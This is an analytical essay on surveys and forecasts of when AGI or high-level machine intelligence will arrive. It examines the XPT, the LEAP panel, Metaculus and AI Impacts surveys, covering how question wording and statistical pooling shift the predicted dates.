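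Other answers in the follow-up survey are harder to excuse. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. It asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070 and the chance of such growth by 2100.

| Group | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
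| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

In all three groups, the median chance given for 2100 was lower than the median for 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The medians could be inconsistent in this way only if some participants contradicted themselves. The likely cause is that one question used the words "transformative AI" and the other mentioned only growth. People who had spent months making forecasts were still influenced by the label, as they were by example odds in a separate experiment by the XPT team.

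Forecasters with good records also disagree about the date. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 1% and 20.5%. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that passes a demanding Turing test, which explains some of the gap but hardly the thirtyfold difference for 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did.

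### A standing panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions about once a month. The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential policy researchers. Because the panel isn't a random sample, it represents the people the institute considers prominent in these fields, not the average researcher.

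When the first results came out, the panel had 339 experts: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who worked in the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry members worked at five leading AI companies, so LEAP includes only a few of the people AI Impacts is likely to miss. For comparison, the institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to match the American population.

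The share of respondents from each group affects LEAP's pooled figures much less than it did in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. People within each group still disagree a great deal. Across the questions that let respondents express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

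Taking part is more work than filling in a normal questionnaire. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and experts' written explanations averaged 92 words. Turnout has still been high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part, or 82% of the panel, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Each wave has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, covers a wave about whether AI will speed up its own development. The panel therefore covers many topics but has asked most questions only once so far. Even when a question is repeated, the answers can be hard to compare. When the panel forecast the share of work hours that AI would assist, respondents saw a current figure of 2%, which the researchers who produced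 it later revised to about 4%. If the institute repeats the question with the revised figure, any change in the forecast may come from the correction.

### A share of votes or a probability

LEAP's most quoted early result came from a question that many people misread, apparently including its authors. In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, like those Karger and colleagues gave to economists. They then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for the actual state of AI. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper, however, said that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

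The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. If p is her probability, and a and b are the shares she expects in the two cases, the average share is

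s = p·a + (1 − p)·b = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

But the most likely share is 10%, because rapid progress probably won't happen. She could answer 20%, 26% or 10% from the same belief, depending on whether she reports her probability, the average share or the most likely share.

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which favours the average share of 26%. If it used absolute error, 10% would be best. Probably few respondents worked this out, since the question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster has said that he answered the wrong question.

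A 23% share would imply a 16% chance of rapid progress if all the experts had reasoned like this respondent, and exactly 23% if they had all expected the panel to be unanimous and right. Neither is far from the published number. But nobody knows how many experts instead gave the share they thought most likely. If many did, we can infer very little from the 23% about how probable they thought rapid progress was.

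The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives researchers a definite result to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the panel's collective judgment deserves more trust than any one member's, so a forecast of that judgment is useful in itself. He also said that each of the paper's five main findings had other support.

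It makes sense to ask about the expected vote because the answers can be scored, but that doesn't justify leaving out the simpler question of how likely each scenario is. As titotal suggested, a survey can ask both, since the probabilities show what people believe. Karger and colleagues' later study of economists asked directly how likely each scenario was to match reality best. While titotal accepted that the other findings stand despite the error, he pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers cared most about the one with the error.

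A commenter on titotal's post separately objected that the slow scenario isn't slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which the commenter considered very unlikely by 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than this could still sensibly choose "slow" as the closest match. The description of the result is harder to defend, because Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as progress levelling off near current abilities, but no AI system in 2025 could do everything in the scenario.

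### AGI by majority vote

The AGI question in the April and May 2026 wave also depends on a vote. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. This is a yes-or-no event, so the question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. Respondents then gave the year in which they would expect this majority to form, if it does.

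The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

These years leave out the 20% chance that no majority will form this century. Multiplying the probability attached to each year by 0.8 accounts for that chance, but only approximately, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different respondents.

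| Year | Chance if a majority forms before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only around 2057, so the claim "Experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" puts the date about seven years too early.

To meet this definition of AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. An AI that surpassed top lawyers, accountants and programmers but only matched the average psychotherapist would not count. The definition is less demanding in two ways than the one for HLMI, which AI Impacts' respondents most recently placed at 2042. It doesn't require robotics, and it allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people.

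(The institute's summary also contains a footnote with a different definition, under which a system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The longer version is presumably the one that respondents answered, because the summary presents it as part of the question.)

Another forecast from the same wave suggests that the demanding definition makes the predicted date much later. The experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. They apparently expect about two decades between AI that can usually do a programmer's day of work and AI that beats the top 10% of professionals in every office job.

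The vote could shift the year in either direction. If AI met the definition in 2045 but half the panel needed three years of evidence to accept it, a forecaster who foresaw this would answer 2048. A majority could also accept a system too early because they know little about an occupation in which it fails. The institute has planned three years of LEAP, and the panelists who would vote in 2050 may be different people with different habits of judgment, so respondents have to forecast those people's opinions as well as the technology.

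In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP, they expected AGI three years earlier than experts, and they also expected the eight-hour software milestone sooner, in 2028. This reversal suggests that superforecasters no longer reliably expect later dates than experts, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds, because the definitions and many of the participants differ between the two projects.

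### The first repeated question

The AGI question was new in that wave, so LEAP can't yet show whether its members' predicted dates are changing. But the same wave repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Each respondent divides 100% among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

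The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered, changes in who was recruited can't explain the increase. The gap between the two groups also narrowed by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without structured debate like the XPT's. Nine months of AI news may have done more to bring the groups closer together than four months of debate did in the XPT, though the scale is coarse and the question isn't about dates.

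A panel can also show changes in individual forecasts that averages hide. Between the two waves, 15% of these people raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the small net increase. Some of the movement is probably noise, because people asked to spread 100% over a scale won't do it the same way twice.

About 400 experts and superforecasters belonged to the panel in 2025, so roughly a third of them missed at least one of the two waves. If the people who lost interest were those who found AI less important than they had expected, the measured increase is too large.

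Two more waves followed in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from 19 May to 10 June, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers those from 16 June to 7 July. Neither gives a new date for AGI among its main results. Both use the slow and rapid scenarios as assumptions. For example, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 85 in 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 95 if it is rapid. This use raises no question about votes, because respondents don't have to say how likely the scenarios are.

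### Metaculus

Unlike a panel, Metaculus lets anyone forecast at any time and revise whenever they like. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and both define it by a set of tests that one system must pass.

Both questions about general AI use tests that don't require it to do a person's job. For the "first general AI system", the tests are a two-hour Turing test, exam questions across many fields, interview-level programming problems, and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. For "weakly general" AI, they are an easier Turing test, a reading comprehension test, school-level mathematics, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

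The first of these is nearly the same as the XPT's question about advanced AI, with the model car in place of the video game, so the forecasts can be compared fairly directly. Hadshar reports that the Metaculus median was 2040 on 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed. The XPT's experts said 2046 and its superforecasters 2060. Assembling the car should make the Metaculus version harder, but its date was the earliest, so the difference must come mainly from who was forecasting. People choose whether to forecast AGI on Metaculus, and those who think it is near have more reason to do so.

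By 26 July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system had moved to October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. The median for weakly general AI was August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters. It was also 2028 in October 2022, so it hardly changed in almost four years, while the median for the stronger milestone moved eight years earlier. One possible reason is that the question on weakly general AI can't resolve until someone runs an odd collection of tests on a single system, and better AI doesn't make that happen any sooner.

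The October 2032 date is 18 years before the LEAP experts' conditional median and about 25 years before their overall median. The two groups could agree about the technology and still give dates this far apart, because a system that passes four tests may be far from outperforming the best professionals in every office job. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, which probably adds to the gap, but no one has asked both groups the same question at the same time.

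Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, so they reflect news quickly. One XPT team noticed that the median for weakly general AI had moved six years closer during 2022. But forecasters join and leave, so the median can shift without anyone revising their view, a problem that panels solve. In 2025, the median for general AI was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, it was late 2032. Metaculus could find out whether its forecasters had become more cautious by comparing only those who made forecasts in both years.

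## Experiments with the wording of the questions

Two surveys that give different dates for the same event usually differ in both their respondents and their questions. A single survey can separate these causes by randomly assigning each respondent one of two versions of a question. With enough respondents, both groups contain about the same mix of optimists and sceptics, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question.

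### Asking for years or for probabilities

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some people how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities format) and others how probable HLMI was within a given number of years (the fixed-years format). Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among the 875 people who gave usable answers in the first format, and after 34 years among the 837 who did so in the second.

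A doubling is too large a difference to be due to chance. If the logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.7, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey, typical answers in two random groups of this size should differ by less than about 17% in 95% of cases (1.96 × 1.7 × √(1/875 + 1/837) ≈ 0.16, and e^0.16 ≈ 1.17).

The change of format moved the headline date for HLMI by 17 years, more than some factors that seem far more important. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, and the headline date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

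The curve-fitting behind the aggregate forecast isn't to blame, because the raw answers show the same pattern. Adamczewski lists the median answers for HLMI:

| Chance supplied by the question | Median answer | Date supplied by the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | in 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | in 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | in 40 years | 50% |

Among respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the median was 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. These medians are comparable because if half of the first group puts the 50% point within 20 years, that half must think the chance of HLMI within 20 years is at least 50%.

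The raw medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) allow a more direct check, because for nine combinations of event and date, both formats give an answer for the same date. For example, when the survey asked how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance that machines could replace surgeons, the median answer was 50 years. When it instead asked for the chance within 50 years, the median answer was 50%.

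| Years from 2016 | Event | Chance, among those who supplied years | Chance, among those who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Truck driver automatable | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | Surgeon automatable | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | Truck driver automatable | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | Retail salesperson automatable | 90% | 60% |
| 40 | HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| 50 | Surgeon automatable | 90% | 50% |
| 50 | AI researcher automatable | 50% | 10% |
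| 50 | An occupation the respondent named as among the last | 10% | 3.5% |
| 50 | FAOL | 10% | 3% |

The formats produce nearly the same answers about the next ten years, but answers about a date fifty years away can differ by 40 percentage points. People probably have firmer beliefs about the near future, so the format affects their answers less.

Even so, the format affects forecasts for fairly ordinary jobs. In 2023, the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave retail sales a 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2043. Adamczewski points out that only about 15% of those who supplied years gave a later date, so a typical forecast from the first group would have been unusually late in the second.

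While preparing the 2016 survey, the team also saw the effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence "modest" and notes that the team hadn't seen this bias elsewhere. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* does cite earlier research in which the two formats produced different answers, but it found no clear guidance in that research on which format is more accurate.

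AI Impacts doesn't explain the effect. One plausible cause is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number in the question. "How many years until a 90% chance of HLMI?" implies that HLMI will almost certainly arrive eventually. A respondent who doubts this has to type "never" into a box meant for a number, whereas in the fixed-years format the same person can enter a low percentage. People may also hesitate to write "90%" about something unprecedented, yet be willing to write "50 years" when the question supplies the 90%.

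The dates in the fixed-years format can also act as anchors. Offering 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that these are sensible dates to think about, and an unsure respondent may enter three rising round numbers. The medians of 10%, 30% and 50% look a little like that pattern. But respondents don't enter the same numbers for every event. In 2016, the median chance for ten years ahead was 50% for truck drivers and 0% for FAOL.

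AI Impacts could measure this anchoring by asking some respondents about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 25, 50 and 100. If both groups gave similar percentages, the answers would be weak evidence of when people expect HLMI.

The format also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues all asked respondents for years, which produces earlier dates. The 2023 survey's comparable date for HLMI is therefore 2040 (17 years from 2023), not the published 2047, which combines both formats.

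### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also randomly assigns respondents to a question about HLMI or one about FAOL. The predicted date for FAOL has been much later in all four waves, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The gap has shrunk since 2022 only because both predicted waits, counted from the year of the survey, have become shorter. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and has been about four times as long in every wave since.

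Adamczewski's raw medians for FAOL in 2023 show the gap in both formats:

| Chance supplied by the question | Median answer | Date supplied by the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 years | in 10 years | 0% |
| 50% | 70 years | in 20 years | 2% |
| 90% | 100 years | in 50 years | 10% |

The median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 70 years, compared with 20 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The FAOL estimates also varied more in absolute terms. The middle 70% ranged from 20 to 200 years, compared with 7 to 50 years for HLMI.

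By their definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, since occupations are made up of tasks. HLMI could come later because people also do tasks that aren't part of any occupation. FAOL is also worded slightly more loosely, requiring only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the tasks.

Strictly, HLMI includes noticing what needs to be done next, because that is also a task workers have to do. A machine that passed a separate test on each of a nurse's other duties might still be unable to get through a shift if it didn't notice which patient needed attention next. Respondents may not read "every task" so strictly, though, since Zhang and colleagues got almost the same date when they asked about 90% of tasks.

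The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, so the random assignment shows that these differences together affect people's answers, but not which differences are responsible. Other answers in the survey help narrow this down.

In the questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022), only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes the assumption that science continues without "major negative disruption", so a respondent who fears a world war could reasonably give a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

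If respondents consider HLMI and FAOL the same event and answer differently only because of the clause, then the chance of FAOL by some date is at least the chance of no disruption by that date, multiplied by the chance of HLMI by that date if no disruption occurs. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. For fear of disruption to explain this gap, respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding disruption for ten years at no more than 6.0 / 18.3, or 33%.

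For the clause to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see at least a 67% chance that something seriously disrupts science within ten years. The same calculation for 20 years (34.7% and 12.3%) gives at least 65%, so nearly all the risk would have to fall in the first decade. Hardly anyone can believe that, though the clause may account for a small part of the gap.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest, based on testing the questions, that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, the need for robots would lead respondents to give later dates for FAOL but not for HLMI. But AI research involves little physical work, and respondents also dated its automation later than HLMI. In 2016, the median wait for a 50% chance was 50 years for the automation of AI research and 40 years for HLMI. In 2023, the aggregate date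 for AI research was again later than the one for HLMI.

The jobs that respondents named as among the last to become automatable also suggest this. The largest category in 2023 was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare, which includes surgery, with 56.

The preprint also suggests that respondents read FAOL as requiring employers to replace people, although both questions included an instruction to ignore adoption. "Automation of labor" does sound like something that happens in workplaces. But if this reading were the main cause, ordinary jobs should also have received distant dates, and in 2016 the median forecast put a 50% chance only 10 years away for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople. Perhaps respondents expected adoption to be slow only in some occupations. American factories took decades to benefit from electricity, but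 even a delay that long would not account for the whole 69-year gap.

Before respondents estimate when full automation of labor (FAOL) will be possible, they estimate when four specific jobs, including AI researcher, could be fully automated. They then do the same for an occupation they named as likely to be among the last. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't follow a similar set of questions about single jobs.

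The answers about this last occupation are very close to those about FAOL. In 2016, the median wait for the three probabilities was 50, 100 and 200 years for the last occupation, and 50, 90 and 200 years for FAOL. The two should match, because all occupations are automatable only when the last one is. Strictly, the 90 should be at least 100, because occupations can't all be automatable before one of them is. People who have just estimated 100 years for the hardest job they know have little reason to estimate 40 years for all jobs together.

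But this can't be the whole explanation, because the date for AI researchers was already later than the date for HLMI, and respondents gave it before they had to name a last occupation. The gap seems to appear as soon as people think about a particular demanding job. AI researchers know what is difficult about their own work but picture nothing specific when asked about "every task". Walsh asked about 70 occupations before he asked about HLMI and got a late date for HLMI, which fits this explanation, though his respondents also differed from Müller and Bostrom's.

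Of these explanations, the effect of thinking about concrete jobs has the most support. AI Impacts made a stronger claim in 2016: "Asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts." That experiment couldn't show this, because the people who considered specific jobs also got a different final question. A proper test needs two groups that forecast when HLMI will arrive and two that forecast when FAOL will, with only one group in each pair considering specific jobs first. If the job questions cause the gap, asking them first should make HLMI forecasts decades later, and leaving them out should make FAOL forecasts decades earlier.

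FAOL may also mean different things to different respondents. Adamczewski's charts show that for dates such as 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents puts the chance of FAOL near zero and another puts it near 100%. Answers about HLMI never split so sharply. One would expect two clusters if some people read FAOL as much the same thing as HLMI and others read it as the replacement of every worker. However, the charts combine both question formats, and people asked for years gave much earlier dates than people asked for probabilities, so the format could have produced some of the split.

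### Extrapolating from progress so far

The survey's third route to a date, which extrapolates each researcher's estimate of past progress and gave a median of 19 years, avoids both of these choices. It asks for neither a date nor a probability, and it doesn't mention occupations. For someone who has worked in an area for y years and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance in that time,

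whole journey = y / f, and time remaining = y / f − y.

The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Someone who saw the area make a quarter of the progress needed in that time would expect all of it to take 20 years, with 15 still to go.

The formula that Grace and colleagues describe gives the total time, including the years already spent, and they don't mention subtracting those years. If they didn't subtract them, the median time remaining is probably closer to 14 years than to 19.

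Small changes in a very rough judgment change the result substantially. If our five-year researcher puts the fraction at 20%, covering the full distance takes 25 years, and at 30% it takes 17. Few people could say which fraction is right, especially since the distance to human level has no unit. The target is also lower than HLMI, because it requires only "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", with no condition on cost.

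It is also unclear what progress in separate areas implies for AI as a whole. Some areas, such as speech recognition, are abilities that HLMI would need, while others, such as reinforcement learning, are methods. Grace and colleagues point out that if one or two methods were enough to automate everything, HLMI could arrive while most of the other methods were still far from human level.

AI Impacts took the extrapolation method from the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it implied much longer waits than direct questions did. The 19 years are therefore weak evidence that the HLMI date is the better one.

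### When examples change the answer a million times over

The largest wording effect in this field involves estimates of the risk of human extinction rather than dates. In an experiment that Ezra Karger and others on the XPT team published in 2023, college graduates estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. According to Grace and colleagues, people who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who did not, roughly the difference between 1% and 1 in 100 million.

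One of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The people who saw the examples also had to answer in the form "1 in X", so the experiment changed two things at once. Someone who thinks in percentages may never consider anything between 0% and 1%, whereas the "1 in X" form makes it easy to give a much smaller probability.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its own respondents write "5%" when they mean something tiny. A researcher who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny numbers. AI Impacts also knows of only one experiment that found such a large effect.

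Experience doesn't seem to lead experts to give very low probabilities. In the AI Impacts survey, the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. If familiarity with small probabilities were enough to lower the estimates, one would expect the first group to give the lower figure. But this comparison isn't an experiment, and the difference may arise because worried people have more reason to think about the subject.

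Some changes of wording barely affect experts' answers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly added an example about bias in AI to its definition of safety research, which made no significant difference to respondents' views on how much society should prioritise such research (p = 0.564). It also randomly assigned versions of the extinction question. Of the people asked about extinction or a similar disaster from AI in general, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked about one caused by a failure to control AI. Chance could easily produce that difference. The medians, 5% and 10%, look like a large framing effect because the more specific event can't be more likely than the general one, but so many people answer 5% or 10% that a small shift in opinion can double the median.

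An effect of six orders of magnitude on probabilities can't carry over directly to dates. A probability can be arbitrarily small, but a million times the median wait for HLMI would be 20 million years. The closest parallel is the probabilities experts give for particular dates. In 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a factor of 1,000. By 2023, the medians were 30% and 2%, a factor of 15. The 2016 factor probably exaggerates the effect, because a median near zero depends on whether doubtful respondents enter 0%, 0.01% or 1%.

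Examples could still move experts' dates by decades. The question about the last occupation may already have this effect, because respondents write down a distant date just before they give one for FAOL. Researchers could test this by showing one random group a list of inventions that took a century and another group a list of inventions that took ten years, then asking both about HLMI. If the experts had settled beliefs, the two groups would give similar dates.

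### Which wording to trust

Wording experiments measure how much two sets of answers differ, but not how accurate either set is. The 17-year and 34-year forecasts from 2023 would both be too late if HLMI arrived in 2030, and both far too early if it arrived in 2100. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate. That is a reasonable compromise, but the combined date is no more likely to be right just because it lies between the other two.

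If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the HLMI and FAOL forecasts can't both be right, and at least one is off by decades. The inconsistency doesn't show which is more accurate. The FAOL date may be better because respondents had to think about real jobs and their difficulties, or the HLMI date may be better because respondents hadn't just been led to dwell on the hardest job they could imagine.

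A larger survey would not close the gap between the versions. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable". That is a fair description of the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL, which in 2023 ranged from 2040 to 2116 depending on the question. It is too strong for the next ten years, where the two formats mostly agree that some jobs are much easier to automate than others.

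The only way to find out which format works better is to compare the forecasts with what happens. AI Impacts can do this for dozens of short-term tasks because it used both formats to ask about them. However, the format that is more accurate for ten-year forecasts may not be more accurate for forecasts for the middle of the century, where the choice of format matters much more.

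## How the statistics change the headline year

Analysts have to turn respondents' answers into a year. In 2024, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts data to see how much the result depends on the method. Fitting the curves better changed almost nothing, but combining them differently moved the early and late dates a great deal. Treating HLMI and FAOL as one question gave a 50% chance by 2073, far from both published dates.

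### Fitting a curve to three points

An analyst can read the raw answers to learn what one group of respondents said about one date, but needs to fit curves to compare answers about different points. Respondents who supplied years answered about different points from those who supplied probabilities, and the fixed-years questions used slightly different dates for HLMI and FAOL. Comparing survey waves also requires curves, because "in 20 years" means a different calendar year in each wave.

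Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. If t is the number of years until the event, the probability density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k),

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the gamma function Γ(k) helps make the total probability equal 1. Because θ only stretches the curve, k alone determines how many times longer the wait for a 90% chance is than the wait for a 50% chance, and how many times longer that is than the wait for a 10% chance. A respondent can choose those two ratios freely, so in general no single k matches both. The curve can pass through two of the three points but usually not the third.

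A gamma curve often comes close to the answers it wasn't fitted to. Suppose a respondent answers 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after a little over 52 years, close to the respondent's 50. But suppose another respondent answers 5, 10 and 100 years, because they expect a breakthrough soon but think the problem will prove very hard if it doesn't come. A gamma curve through their first two points reaches 90% after only 18 years. By year 100, it is practically at 100%, although the respondent gave only a 90% chance.

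Which points the curve misses depends on the loss function, a formula that scores how badly a curve fits. The fitting program picks the curve with the lowest score. If pᵢ is the respondent's probability at each point and qᵢ is the curve's, the two formulas that Adamczewski compares are

squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

Grace and colleagues used squared error, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. Log loss penalises a miss much more heavily when the curve comes close to 0% or 100%, where a few points can turn a real possibility into a near-impossibility. For the respondent who answered 5, 10 and 100 years, the two formulas rank two imperfect curves in opposite order:

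| Curve passes through | Where it misses | Squared error | Log loss above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 years | almost 100% at 100 years instead of 90% | 0.01 | 2.8 |
| 10 and 100 years | about 40% at 5 years instead of 10% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The first curve has the lower squared error because overshooting the 90% point adds little to the total. No probability can exceed 100%, so the overshoot is at most 10 percentage points and adds at most 0.1² = 0.01. Undershooting the 10% point also adds at most 0.01, while a miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. This is consistent with the survey data, where Adamczewski saw that when a gamma curve fitted two points and missed the third, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

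One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave just over 99.98%, which turned odds of 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

He tried two remedies. The first, log loss, avoids the worst distortions, but a gamma curve still can't match all three points. The second uses "flexible" distributions, smooth curves that pass through every point exactly. Their mathematics, which he developed himself, is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can repeat the pooling.

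Neither remedy changed the aggregate forecast much, nor did replacing the gamma with other standard distributions. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason must be that most fits were already acceptable, and the bad ones have limited influence on an average. If 15% of the curves were 10 percentage points too high at some date, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. The gamma curve therefore misrepresents some respondents badly but has little effect on the headline date.

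### Pooling the curves

An analyst can pool the respondents' individual curves vertically, by choosing a year and combining the probabilities that the curves give for it. The analyst can also pool them horizontally, by choosing a probability and combining the years in which the curves reach it.

Suppose three experts give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance by the same year. The table shows three ways of pooling their answers vertically, and what happens if the first expert says 0.02% instead of 2%.

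| Method | Calculation | Result | With 0.02% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (2% + 10% + 90%) / 3 | 34% | 33% |
| Median | middle of 2%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | odds of 1/49, 1/9 and 9; cube root of their product = 0.273; 0.273 / 1.273 | 21% | 5.5% |

Taking the mean is like picking one of the three experts at random and believing them completely. The 90% answer raises the mean a lot because it is far from the others in percentage points. An answer of 0.02% instead of 2% would barely change the mean, although that expert would be saying HLMI is a hundred times less likely.

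The median ignores how far the other answers lie from the middle one. That makes sense if an extreme answer mostly shows whether someone expects an early or late date, and its distance from the middle is noise. But it also means that a well-informed outlier can't move the result any further than a careless one.

The geometric mean of odds treats an extreme answer as if the expert had very strong reasons for it, so the group's figure falls from 21% to 5.5% when one expert says 0.02%. If that expert is just overconfident, the method gives the answer far too much influence. An answer of exactly 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other two experts say. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

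Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey because many respondents gave 0% or 100% outright, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from one or the other. One solution is to winsorize the answers, replacing any beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. In the example, limits of 10% and 90% turn the 2% into 10%, and the geometric mean of odds becomes 32%, close to the arithmetic mean of 34%.

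Adamczewski found roughly the same correspondence in the real data, so averaging probabilities is roughly equivalent to ignoring how far any answer goes below 10% or above 90%. He thinks this discards too much, since half of the respondents were asked when the chance would be exactly 10% and 90%. But he doesn't recommend winsorizing for a headline figure either, because the result would depend largely on the limits chosen.

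Horizontal pooling has a worse problem with extreme answers, because the number of years can't go below zero but has no upper limit. Among people who supplied years for HLMI, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so four such answers among the 875 respondents would be enough to produce that mean (400,000,000 / 875 ≈ 457,000).

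In the 2022 wave, the team had instead replaced "never" with the largest number anyone else gave. If the team had averaged years, this substitution could have moved the forecast by millennia. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because an answer of "never" counts as a probability of practically zero for any date this century, whichever number replaces it.

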